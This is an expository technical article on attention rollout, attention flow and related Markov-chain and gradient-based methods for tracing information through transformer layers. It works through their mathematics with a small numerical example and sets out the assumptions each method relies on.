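# Attention-flow methods for tracing information through transformers, and their mathematical assumptions

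## What attention weights are, and why they are read as information flow

Attention-flow methods estimate how much each part of an input contributes to what a transformer computes later. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and updates those vectors in a series of layers. Within a layer, the vector at each position receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from other positions and its own. The weights in that sum are called attention weights, and they form square tables that anyone running the model can print.

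Attention-flow methods join these tables across layers into a network of links between tokens, and calculate how much of each input token reaches each later position. Analysts usually use them for diagnosis. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two such methods and tried them on a model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because "key" is singular, and an analyst would want to know whether the model's prediction also depended on "key". Whether attention weights can show this depends on what they do inside a layer.

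### One layer, step by step

A layer receives one vector, x_i, for each position i. The attention part of the layer has several heads (eight in the 2017 design), which process the same vectors in parallel. Each head multiplies x_i by one learned matrix to get a query, and every x_j by another to get a key. The dot product of query i and key j (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is the score for that pair. The head divides this score by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because they suspected that large scores would leave almost no gradient for training.

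The softmax function turns the scores of one receiving position into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose position 2 has a score of 1.39 with token 1 and a score of 0 with itself. The exponentials are about 4 and 1, their sum is 5, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weights of each receiving position sum to one, and they are all positive if the scores are finite.

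In models that write text from left to right, a position must not draw on tokens that the model has yet to predict. The causal mask prevents this by setting the head's score for every later token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens get zero attention weight. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, already described the purpose of the mask as preventing "leftward information flow".

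The weights of one head form the attention matrix A, with receiving positions as rows and source positions as columns. Entry A(i, j) is the weight that receiving token i gives to token j. A causal mask makes every entry above the diagonal zero, so the matrix is lower triangular, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes in its review of the architecture. BERT, a Google model used in much of the research on attention, has no such mask, so every position can attend to every other.

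So far the head has only fixed proportions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in three steps. The head multiplies each x_j by a value matrix, which gives a shorter vector; it adds up these value vectors with the attention weights as coefficients; and it multiplies the sum by an output matrix, which restores the full length. With the weights held fixed all of this is linear, so the value matrix and the output matrix merge into a single matrix W_h, the value-output map of head h. The layer then adds the results of all its heads to the vector that came in:

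x_i′ = x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) W_h x_j

The lone x_i on the right is the residual connection, which carries each token's vector forward unchanged. The sums run over all heads h and, under a causal mask, over the tokens j up to and including i. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula as the standard description of GPT-like models.

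The layer has two more parts, neither of which appears in the attention matrix. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), follows the attention step and acts on each position separately. It multiplies a vector by a matrix, passes every entry through a nonlinear function (the 2017 version replaced negative numbers with zero), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the original vector. Normalisation keeps the vectors at a workable size by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition. According to Ferrando and colleagues, modern models normalise before each block, and some, such as Llama 2, use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips the subtraction. In models that normalise before each block, the x_j inside the sum is the normalised vector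 and the x_i outside it is not.

Not all transformers use the standard residual connection. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) works with a newer design that replaces the plain running sum with a learned weighting of earlier layers' outputs, so the separate x_i term no longer has a fixed coefficient of one.

### The weight is one factor of the contribution

In the formula, token j contributes the vector A_h(i, j) W_h x_j to position i, but the attention matrix holds only the number A_h(i, j). For this reason, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) criticizes the common practice of reading weights alone. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, as above, and W_h turns x_1 into a vector of length 0.1 and x_2 into a vector of length 2. The contributions then have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so the second token contributes five times as much as the first with a quarter of the weight.

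Trained models sometimes give large attention weights to short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences and, for each head, compared each weight with the length of the vector it multiplies. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage, receives very large weights, but its transformed vectors tend to be short where the weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little to the output. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06, so short vectors do not systematically cancel large weights. The lengths still vary, typically by about 22% around a head's average, so they are worth including in the calculation.

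The attention matrix also depends on the vectors it mixes, because queries and keys are computed from the x's. To handle this, Elhage and colleagues run the model once, record every attention matrix, and then run it again with those matrices held fixed. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so it makes sense to ask what each token contributed. This doesn't work for models with feed-forward blocks, because those blocks are nonlinear and there is no unique way to divide a nonlinear function's output among its inputs.

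Freezing the attention weights also discards whatever determined them. Elhage and colleagues found heads, which they named induction heads, that look up an earlier occurrence of the current token and give most of their weight to the token that came after it. An induction head works only because a head in the layer below has already added information about the preceding token to each position, and that information enters through the keys. Someone who has only the induction head's attention matrix can see which token it picked out, but not that another token was the reason.

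### Why the weights invite a reading as flow

Although A leaves out a lot, there is a solid architectural reason to treat it as a record of flow, which is that only attention moves information between positions. The residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward block all work within a single position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes current models the same way, with heads that take in the current and all preceding positions and a feed-forward block that handles each position alone. If we draw a node for every position at every layer and link each node to the nodes it draws on in the layer below, every route by which an input token can influence a later vector is a path through this graph. A token cannot influence a vector if the mask leaves no path between them. A very small weight does not rule out influence, because a different token in that place would have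 a different key and might draw a large weight.

Attention weights are also easy to read as flow because they are proportions. A matrix is row-stochastic if its entries are non-negative and each of its rows sums to one, and softmax makes every attention matrix row-stochastic. The operations that attention-flow methods rely on preserve this property. The average of several row-stochastic matrices is row-stochastic, which is why Abnar and Zuidema could average the heads of each layer into one matrix. The product of two is also row-stochastic. If **1** is a column of ones, then A**1** = **1** means that the rows of A sum to one, and (A2 A1)**1** = A2(A1**1**) = A2**1** = **1**. However, averaging the heads discards their value-output maps, which would be harmless, up to a constant factor, only if all the heads of a layer had the same map.

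Each row of the first layer's attention matrix distributes its weight over input tokens, but by the fifth layer the weight falls on positions whose vectors are already mixtures of tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how fast this mixing proceeds in BERT. For each vector inside the model, they computed how strongly it responds to a small change in each input token, and expressed each response as a share of the total. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and final layer. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions. These figures depend on the measure, which adds up lengths of gradients and so ignores cancellation, but they are strong evidence against reading a late layer's weight on position 7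 as a weight on the seventh word. Attention-flow methods are designed to convert weights on positions into weights on input tokens.

Attention-flow methods compute each token's share of influence on a position, and "information" here refers only to that share. Shannon information, by contrast, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It can be copied, so ten positions can each draw on token 1 without using any of it up. Shares of a position must sum to one, so a larger share for one token means a smaller share for the rest. The two measures can differ widely. In the same BERT experiments, a token's median share of its own last-layer vector was 10.7%, yet Brunner and colleagues could identify the original token from that vector in 93% of cases, using a learned linear map and a search among the tokens of the same passage.

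### Walks, Markov chains and three readings of the weights

Attention-flow methods borrow much of their vocabulary from probability theory, where row-stochastic matrices have long been used. A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a fixed set of states, with probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current one. The entry in row i, column j of its transition matrix is the probability of going from state i to state j. A walk is one sequence of states the process passes through.

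In a simple weather model, each day is either dry or wet. After a dry day, the next is dry with probability 0.9 and wet with probability 0.1. After a wet day, each has probability 0.5. With rows separated by semicolons, the transition matrix is P = [0.9, 0.1; 0.5, 0.5]. If today is dry, the probability that the day after tomorrow is dry is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. This calculation multiplies the probabilities along each route, through a dry or a wet tomorrow, and then adds the results. The matrix product P × P does the same for every pair of states. Over many days, the probabilities approach 5/6 for dry and 1/6 for wet, whatever today's weather. A probability vector that the transition matrix leaves unchanged, such as [5/6, 1/6], is called a stationary distribution.

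If the transition probabilities change from one step to the next, the chain is time-inhomogeneous, and the product of the successive matrices replaces powers of P. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* that multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers amounts to a chain of this kind. Row i lists the sources of position i, so each step goes from a receiver to one of its sources. The walk therefore runs opposite to the order of computation, from the last layer to the input.

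Researchers have read attention weights in three ways. Attention rollout treats each weight as a proportion, multiplies the proportions along every path from a later position to an input token, and sums the products. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest amount that could pass between the two positions. Erel and colleagues treat a single attention matrix as the transition matrix of a Markov chain and apply it repeatedly. Abnar and Zuidema, who proposed rollout and flow, warned that both make "many simplifying assumptions". The places to look for these assumptions are the parts of the layer's formula that all three readings omit: the value-output maps, the feed-forward block and the normalisation.

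### A running example

An example with three tokens and two layers is enough to show how the methods differ. Each layer has one head and a causal mask. Each row of the table is a receiving token, and each cell lists that token's attention weights on positions 1, 2 and 3.

| Receiving token | Layer 1 (A1) | Layer 2 (A2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0, 0.2 |

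Token 1 has no tokens before it, so it gives all its weight to itself. The mask makes the weights above the diagonal exactly zero. The zeros below the diagonal represent very small weights, since softmax never produces exactly zero from a finite score.

If the value-output map leaves every vector unchanged, and we ignore normalisation and the feed-forward block, then after layer 1 position 2 holds x_2 + 0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2 = 0.8x_1 + 1.2x_2, and position 3 holds 0.8x_2 + 1.2x_3. In layer 2, position 3 gives a weight of 0.8 to position 1, 0.2 to itself and almost none to position 2. Its final vector still contains token 2, because position 3 took in token 2 during layer 1, and both the residual connection and the weight of 0.2 carry it forward. Someone who read the layer 2 weights as weights on input tokens would wrongly conclude that token 2 plays no part in that vector.

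## Attention rollout: multiplying attention matrices across layers

In the running example, position 3's final vector includes a contribution from token 2, although the layer 2 weight on token 2 is zero. Attention rollout counts such indirect contributions. Abnar and Zuidema derived it from a graph.

### From paths to a matrix product

In this attention graph, each position at each layer is a node, and each edge to the layer below is weighted by the corresponding attention weight. Abnar and Zuidema interpret that weight as the proportion of information passing along the edge, so they multiply the weights along a path to get the proportion that survives the whole path. In the example, position 3 gives itself a weight of 0.2 in layer 2 and gives token 2 a weight of 0.8 in layer 1, so the proportion for the path through those two edges is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

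Two nodes usually have many paths between them, and the total is the sum over all of them. With two layers, every path from final position i to input token j passes through some middle position m, so the total is

Σ_m A2(i, m) A1(m, j)

This is the definition of entry (i, j) of the matrix product A2 A1. Each further layer adds another matrix on the left.

The matrix product takes far less computation than following each path separately. In a 12-layer model without a causal mask, a passage of 100 tokens has 100^11 paths between one final position and one input token. Abnar and Zuidema say rollout takes on the order of d × n² operations for d layers and n tokens, which here is 120,000 multiplications. That figure is right for a single final position, which needs one row-by-matrix multiplication per layer. Computing the full table for all positions takes n times as many.

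### Adding the residual connection

In the example, the third row of A2 A1 is [0.80, 0.16, 0.04], so token 3 would contribute only 4% of the vector at its own position. This is far too low, because the product leaves out the residual connection.

Abnar and Zuidema put it back by writing a layer as V′ = V + AV = (I + A)V. Here V is a table with one token vector per row, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of I + A sum to two, so they halve the matrix to make the rows sum to one again. The result is the rollout factor F = (I + A)/2. Rollout starts with R_1 = F_1 and adds one layer at a time:

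R_ℓ = F_ℓ R_(ℓ−1), so that R_L = F_L ⋯ F_2 F_1

The halving only divides the final table by 2^L, so it doesn't change any token's share of its row. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) skips it and multiplies the matrices I + A directly, which gives four times R for the two-layer models in that work. The real assumption is in the earlier expression V + AV, which adds a weighted average of the token vectors themselves, whereas a real head first applies its value-output map.

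These are the rollout factors for the running example and their product:

| Receiving token | F1 | F2 | R = F2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.52, 0.48, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.40, 0.24, 0.36 |

The third row of R is a weighted sum of the rows of F1. The weights come from the third row of F2, which puts 0.4 on position 1 and 0.6 on position 3, so the result is 0.4 × [1, 0, 0] + 0.6 × [0, 0.4, 0.6] = [0.40, 0.24, 0.36]. Token 2 now has a share of 24%. The order of multiplication matters, since F1 F2 would give [0.32, 0.32, 0.36] for the same row.

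Multiplying out the brackets shows where each share comes from:

R = (I + A1 + A2 + A2 A1)/4

The four terms are the routes through two layers. Their third rows are [0, 0, 1] for residual connections only, [0, 0.8, 0.2] for attention in layer 1 only, [0.8, 0, 0.2] for attention in layer 2 only, and [0.8, 0.16, 0.04] for attention in both. The average of these rows is again [0.40, 0.24, 0.36].

### The walk from the output back to the input

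Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that every rollout factor is row-stochastic, and so is the product. We can therefore read R as a table of probabilities for a walker who starts at position i in the last layer and moves down one layer at a time. At each layer the walker flips a fair coin. On heads, the walker stays at the same position, which corresponds to the residual connection. On tails, the walker picks a position at random, with the attention weights as probabilities. The chance of moving from i to m at layer ℓ is F_ℓ(i, m). R(i, j) is the chance of ending at input token j, which we get by multiplying these probabilities along each route and summing over all routes.

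*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) defines the rollout product as the transition matrix of a time-inhomogeneous Markov chain on the token positions.

The walk and the simplified model use the same matrix product, evaluated from opposite ends. For the walk, we multiply a row vector with a one at position i and zeros elsewhere by F_L, then by F_(L−1), and so on down to F_1. For the model, we start with the input vectors, apply F_1, and work up to F_L. Matrix multiplication gives the same answer however we group the factors, so the probability that the walk ends at token j equals the coefficient of x_j in the simplified model's output at position i. In the example, a walker from position 3 moves to position 1 with probability 0.4 and then has to stay there. With probability 0.6 it stays at position 3 in the first step, and it then moves to token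 2 with probability 0.4, so it ends at token 2 with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The coin also determines how often the walker takes an attention step. Over 12 layers, the walker takes six such steps on average and none with probability 1/4096. These numbers follow from the factor of one half, so they are the same for any trained 12-layer model.

Analysts usually want one score per token, so they reduce the table R to one row. For a model that classifies from a single position, they take that position's row. Biccari and colleagues added up the columns of R for transformers that predict a person's age from a table of biochemical measurements, with one token per variable. These models average all the final vectors before predicting, so dividing the column sums by the number of tokens gives each variable's share in that average. In the running example, the average row is [0.64, 0.24, 0.12].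 Biccari and colleagues motivate the column sums differently, with a theorem about what happens when all the rows of R become nearly alike.

### When rollout is exact

Rollout correctly describes transformers only under restrictive assumptions, as a simplified layer shows. Suppose a layer has H heads, no normalisation and no feed-forward block, and its attention weights are held at their recorded values. Suppose also that every head's value-output map multiplies each vector by the same positive number c. The heads together then contribute c Σ_h A_h, which equals cH times the average attention matrix Ā. The residual connection has a coefficient of one, so it and Ā have equal weight, as in rollout, if cH = 1. In a layer with eight heads, each head would have to scale vectors to one eighth of their length.

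Under these conditions the layer is exactly I + Ā, and L such layers multiply the input by 2^L R. In the running example, with one head and c = 1, position 3 ends up with 1.6x_1 + 0.96x_2 + 1.44x_3. Dividing these coefficients by four gives the rollout row. Only the coefficients are exact, so if x_1 is a very short vector, it can contribute very little to the sum despite its coefficient share of 0.40.

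For other values of c, the right factor is a different mixture of I and A. Rola writes it as (1 − α)I + αA, where α is the weight of attention, and α = 1/2 gives rollout. Changing α can change which token comes first. With α = 0.2 in both layers, the third row of the example becomes about [0.16, 0.13, 0.71], so token 3 comes first instead of token 1. Rola mentions a family of image models, DINOv2, in which a learned multiplier scales each entry of what a branch adds, so the residual weight is not one half. No single α describes such a model, because different entries of the same vector can have different multipliers.

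The multiple also has to be positive. Suppose the head in each layer of the example reverses the sign of every vector, so that c = −1. The product is then I − A1 − A2 + A2 A1, and position 3 ends up with 0.64x_3 − 0.64x_2. Token 1 has the largest rollout share, but its contribution cancels out. The attention matrices are the same in both versions of the model, so anything computed from them alone is also the same.

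A layer also satisfies the requirement if all its heads have the same attention matrix, because then only the sum of their maps matters. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) assumes this to merge a layer's heads into one map, and calls it "a coarse assumption". Rollout would be exact for such a model if the merged map were the identity. Neither case resembles a trained transformer, where heads normally have different attention patterns and different maps, as measurements inside trained models confirm.

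Normalisation makes rollout inexact even if the maps are ideal. Models that normalise before each block rescale the heads' input but not the residual vector, so a position with a long vector keeps more of itself, relative to what it takes in, than the factor of one half implies. The feed-forward block's nonlinearity also makes rollout inexact.

### What an attention-only layer computes

Let us drop the assumption about the maps and keep the others: the attention weights are fixed, and there is no normalisation or feed-forward block. To write such a layer as one matrix, we stack the vectors of all the positions into a single long column. The Kronecker product A ⊗ W is a large matrix made of blocks, in which block (i, j) is the whole matrix W multiplied by the number A(i, j). The layer is then

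T = I + Σ_h A_h ⊗ W_h

The left factor of each product determines which positions the head connects, and the right factor determines how the head transforms the vectors it moves between them.

Kronecker products multiply by a simple rule, (A ⊗ W)(B ⊗ V) = (AB) ⊗ (WV). Elhage and colleagues use it to expand a whole model into a sum over paths. Let h run over the heads of the first layer and k over the heads of the second. Two layers together give

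T2 T1 = I + Σ_h A_h ⊗ W_h + Σ_k A_k ⊗ W_k + Σ_k Σ_h (A_k A_h) ⊗ (W_k W_h)

Elhage and colleagues call the terms in the last sum virtual attention heads. Each is a pair of heads, one taking the other's output as input, with its own attention matrix A_k A_h and map W_k W_h. At every layer a path can go through any head or the residual connection, so the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13^12 paths, about 23 trillion.

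Rollout has a counterpart to the last sum. The product of the head averages of two layers is

Ā2 Ā1 = (1/H²) Σ_k Σ_h A_k A_h

Multiplying head averages gives an average over all pairs of heads that counts every pair equally. The real model multiplies each pair's attention matrix by that pair's own map, W_k W_h, and these maps can differ greatly in size and can cancel. An average that reflected the model would have to include these maps, which no set of positive numbers can replace in general.

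To see how much this matters, we can keep the weights of the running example and give each token's vector two entries. The layer 1 head copies only the first entry, and the layer 2 head copies only the second. The second head then transmits nothing that the first head wrote, so W_k W_h = 0 and the virtual head contributes nothing. The first entry of position 3's final vector is 0.8 times token 2's first entry plus 1.2 times token 3's. The second entry is 0.8 times token 1's second entry plus 1.2 times token 3's. The shares are [0, 0.4, 0.6] for the first entry and [0.4, 0, 0.6] for the second, but rollout gives [0.40, 0.24, 0.36] for both. Elhage and colleagues note that heads in real models have far fewer dimensions than the vectors they read from and write to, so they can easily use separate parts of those vectors. In the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, virtual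 heads had little effect on the predictions.

Applying rollout to each head separately and averaging the results at the end leaves out paths that pass through differently numbered heads. With two heads per layer, it would link head 1 only to head 1 and head 2 only to head 2, although the numbering is arbitrary and gives no reason to prefer those links. Abnar and Zuidema also warn against this because the feed-forward block mixes the heads' outputs, though the path expansion shows that heads in successive layers combine even without that block. To study a particular head, they multiply its attention matrix by the rollout of all the layers below, with the heads in those layers merged.

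*Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) traces the answers of multimodal language models back to regions of a video. It keeps the product of attention matrices but changes the average over heads, giving more weight to those that attend strongly to the visual tokens. This may well remove noise, but it still weights each head by a single number where the model uses a matrix, so it would not help in the two-entry example above.

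The head average can be made exact if we are willing to give up a single number per edge. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian*, prove that the combined output of a layer's heads is exactly

H Σ_j Ā(i, j) O(i, j) x_j, with O(i, j) = Σ_h A_h(i, j) W_h / Σ_h A_h(i, j)

The matrix O(i, j) is a weighted average of the heads' maps, with weights proportional to each head's attention on the edge (i, j). If every head gives that edge zero weight, O(i, j) can be any matrix.

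Suppose layer 2 of the example has two heads whose weights at position 3 are [1, 0, 0] and [0.6, 0, 0.4]. Their average is still [0.8, 0, 0.2]. The first head passes vectors on unchanged and the second reverses their sign, so together they add 0.4x_1 − 0.4x_3. The formula gives the same coefficients. On the edge from position 3 to position 1, O is (1 − 0.6)/1.6 = 0.25 times the identity, so the contribution is 2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. On the edge from position 3 to itself, O is minus the identity, so the contribution is 2 × 0.2 × (−1) = −0.4.

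Along a path through several layers, the attention weights multiply to one number and the O matrices multiply to one matrix. Lin and colleagues show that rollout keeps the number and discards the matrix. Their theorem covers the attention part of a single layer, and they say they have no such result for a full transformer block.

### Transition Attention Maps

Rollout also ignores what the model does with the final vectors, a limitation that would remain even if all the maps were ideal. If an image shows an elephant and a zebra, rollout gives the same scores whether we want to explain the model's score for "elephant" or for "zebra". Yuan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Information Flow Inside Vision Transformers Using Markov Chain*, tried to fix this with Transition Attention Maps, which combines a Markov chain across layers with gradients of the class score.

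They designed it for vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and the model classifies the image from that token's final vector. The method begins with the class token's row in the last layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads. Call this row s. At each layer below, the method replaces s by

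½ s + ½ s A

This is the same as multiplying s by the rollout factor (I + A)/2, so the chain is rollout without the residual term in the last layer. The effect can be large. If we treat token 3 of the running example as the class token, s starts as [0.8, 0, 0.2] and becomes [0.80, 0.08, 0.12], whereas rollout gives [0.40, 0.24, 0.36]. The change makes some sense, because the class token starts from a learned vector that contains nothing from the image, and the residual term would send much of the weight back to it.

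The gradient half of the method adapts integrated gradients, a technique for dividing a model's output among its inputs. An ordinary gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change at the actual input, which can be misleading. For example, if a function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 afterwards, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though the output would fall to 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, usually a straight line (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). In the example, the average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x gives 1, the full difference in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction, a property called completeness.

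Yuan and colleagues start from a black image as the baseline and brighten it to the actual image in 20 equal steps. At each step they compute the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to the last layer's attention weights. They average these gradients, set negative values to zero, and multiply the result by s, token by token. A patch scores highly if the chain reaches it often and if more attention to it in the last layer would raise the class score. The product no longer has completeness, so the scores rank patches but do not divide up the model's output. Completeness is lost because the method discards negative values and multiplies by s where integrated gradients would multiply by a change in the input.

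Another option is to leave the earliest layers out of the product. Yuan and colleagues got their best results in most tests by omitting the first four of 12 layers, and they suggest that these layers mainly extract local features that carry little information about the class. That may be right, but the resulting scores belong to positions after layer 4, where each vector already mixes several patches, and the method displays them as if they belonged to the original patches. Rollout was meant to avoid treating later positions as input patches. The better results, including an advantage over plain rollout, are evidence that the highlighted patches matter to the model, but they don't show that the chain traces where the information came from.

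GAE also uses gradients, multiplying the attention maps by the positive part of their gradients before rolling them out, according to *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026). In *Explaining ViTs Using Information Flow*, Walker, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) argued that transition matrices alone are not expressive enough to explain vision transformers, and their method adds the patches' vectors to the calculation. This fits the path expansion, in which the effect of an edge depends on both the attention weight and the vector that travels along it.

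### The assumptions behind rollout

Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report attribution scores together with the assumptions behind them. For rollout, the first seven assumptions below must hold for R to contain the model's true coefficients. The last two concern how people use those coefficients.

1. The attention weights are fixed. Rollout takes the recorded weights as given, so it misses a token whose only effect is to change where a later head attends.
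2. Each head passes on every vector unchanged, apart from a positive scale that is the same for all vectors. A real value-output map can also rotate a vector, reverse it, or erase part of it.
3. All the heads in a layer have the same scale, so that a plain average represents them.
4. The residual connection and the attention heads have equal weight, at every layer and every position.
5. Normalisation does not change the proportions in which a vector combines the input tokens.
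6. The feed-forward blocks do not change those proportions either.
7. Every attention matrix is row-stochastic. Softmax guarantees this, but matrices that include the sign or size of a head's contribution can have negative entries or rows with other sums.
8. The shares of different input tokens are comparable. Under a causal mask, early tokens are open to more positions than late ones. Abnar and Zuidema tested models without a mask, and they advise a correction for models that have one.
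9. A token with a large share in a vector has a large effect on the output that the model computes from it. Even exact coefficients would not guarantee this, because the output may depend on only a small part of the vector. Testing it requires changing the input and running the model again.

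## Attention flow: attention weights as capacities

Attention flow scores a token by computing a maximum flow on the same graph as rollout, with the same edge weights. An edge of weight 0.4 can carry any amount up to 0.4, whereas in rollout it passes on exactly 40% of what it receives.

### Flows and cuts

A flow network is a directed graph in which every edge from u to v has a capacity c(u, v) ≥ 0. One node is the source s and another is the sink t. A flow assigns an amount f(u, v) to each edge. This amount cannot exceed the edge's capacity, and the total entering any node other than s or t must equal the total leaving it. Abnar and Zuidema place the source at the later position and the sink at an input token, so the flow runs from the output down to the input, like the walk behind rollout. Reversing every edge and swapping the source and sink would give the same maximum flow.

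The largest flow is the solution of a linear programme, a problem in which the constraints and the quantity to maximise are all linear:

maximise Σ_v f(s, v)

subject to 0 ≤ f(u, v) ≤ c(u, v) for every edge, and Σ_u f(u, v) = Σ_w f(v, w) for every node v other than s and t

A cut divides the nodes into two groups, with the source in one and the sink in the other. Its capacity is the total capacity of the edges from the source's group to the sink's group. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest cut capacity. *I-CARE* (2026), a paper about unlearning in image generators, outlines the standard proof. All flow from the source to the sink has to cross every cut, so it can't exceed any cut's capacity.

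For the other direction, we start with a maximum flow and mark every node we can reach from the source, either along edges with spare capacity or backwards along edges that carry flow. The sink stays unmarked, because a route to it would let us increase the flow, so the marked and unmarked nodes form a cut. Every edge from a marked node to an unmarked node is full, and every edge from an unmarked node to a marked node is empty, since otherwise we would have marked more nodes. The flow therefore equals the capacity of this cut.

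### The running example

From position 3's output, edges lead to position 1 (capacity 0.4) and position 3 (capacity 0.6) in the layer below. Position 1 has a single edge, of capacity 1, to input token 1. Position 3 has an edge of capacity 0.4 to token 2 and one of capacity 0.6 to token 3. Each input token has only one route, so its maximum flow is the capacity of the narrowest edge on that route:

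- token 1: min(0.4, 1) = 0.4
- token 2: min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4
- token 3: min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6

Rollout gave 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36, ranking token 1 highest. Attention flow ranks token 3 highest for the same model, input and factors.

Position 2's output has two routes to token 1. The route through position 1 can carry min(0.2, 1) = 0.2, and the route through position 2 can carry min(0.8, 0.4) = 0.4. The routes share no edge, so the maximum flow is their sum, 0.6. In larger graphs, many routes share edges, and adding their capacities can exceed what a shared edge can carry. Attention flow therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm, whereas rollout needs only a matrix product.

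Tokens 1 and 2 tie in the first calculation because a bottleneck of 0.4 limits both. Similar bottlenecks probably explain why Abnar and Zuidema's heatmaps show flow scores spread fairly evenly over a set of highly attended tokens, while rollout scores are concentrated on fewer of them.

### Why flow is never smaller than rollout

If the factors are row-stochastic, the maximum flow from position i to token j is at least R(i, j), the rollout share. We can prove this by building a flow of exactly that value out of the random walk that starts at i. Give each edge the probability that the walk uses it and then ends at token j. For an edge from a to b in layer ℓ, this is

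f(a, b) = P(i → a) × F_ℓ(a, b) × P(b → j)

where P(i → a) is the probability that a walk from i reaches a, and P(b → j) is the probability that a walk from b ends at j.

The flow f satisfies both constraints. The two probabilities are at most one, so f(a, b) is at most the capacity F_ℓ(a, b). A walk that enters an intermediate node also leaves it, so the amounts entering and leaving are equal. The total leaving i is the probability that the walk ends at j, which is R(i, j). So f is a permitted flow of value R(i, j), and the maximum flow is at least R(i, j).

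For token 2 in the example, the construction puts 0.24 on each of two edges with capacities 0.6 and 0.4. Neither edge is full, so the maximum flow is higher, at 0.4. For token 1, the construction already fills the edge of capacity 0.4, so flow and rollout give the same value.

The proof works only if the rows sum to at most one. If we use I + A without halving it, each of the two layers doubles rollout's values for position 3, which become 1.6, 0.96 and 1.44. The flows double only once, to 0.8, 0.8 and 1.2, so the inequality fails for all three tokens. Rescaling every layer doesn't change the ranking under either method, but the two sets of scores are comparable only if the factors are row-stochastic.

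Flow scores can be much larger than rollout scores. In a model with n tokens, no causal mask, at least two layers, and a capacity of 1/n on every edge, rollout gives each token a score of 1/n. A flow can send 1/n through each of the n positions in the layer below and collect it all at the chosen token, so every token gets a maximum flow of 1. With 100 tokens, each token's rollout score is 0.01 and its flow score is 1.

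### What a capacity would have to mean

The flows in the running example add up to 1.4 because each is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every edge available. The flow to token 2 puts 0.4 on the edge from position 3 to itself in layer 2, and the flow to token 3 puts 0.6 on the same edge. That edge has a capacity of 0.6, so it could not carry both flows at once. A flow of 0.6 to token 3 therefore does not mean that token 3 supplied 60% of any total.

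The total becomes one if we join all the input tokens to a single sink and compute one joint flow. The factors' rows sum to one, so at most one unit can leave position 3, and the random walk shows that the network can carry the whole unit. The rollout row is always one of the maximum joint flows, but there are usually many others, which complicates the dispute over Shapley values below.

It is also unclear what a capacity would correspond to in a transformer. Water that goes down one pipe can't also go down another, whereas attention copies what it reads. *InfoFlow* (2026), a framework for analyzing transformers with several layers, represents each position by the set of input positions whose information is still accessible from its vector. When one position reads another, it gains the other's information and the other loses nothing. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which uses attention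 to assign credit to tokens during reinforcement learning, points out that raw attention weights violate conservation. Each receiving token's weights sum to one, but nothing fixes the total that a source token gives out. In layer 1 of the example, the weights on token 1 are 1, 0.8 and 0, so it gives out 1.8 units.

A capacity should be an upper limit, but an attention weight isn't one, because the value-output map can lengthen the vector that the weight multiplies. A large weight doesn't guarantee an effect either. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracking data through applications built on language models, proves that for any attention pattern there are heads through which a given token has no local effect, even if nearly all the weight is on that token. The simplest such head has a value-output map of zero. Contributions, unlike capacities, can also be negative, which is one reason *Through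 the Looking Glass* (2026) rejects maximum flow for combining signed contributions along paths.

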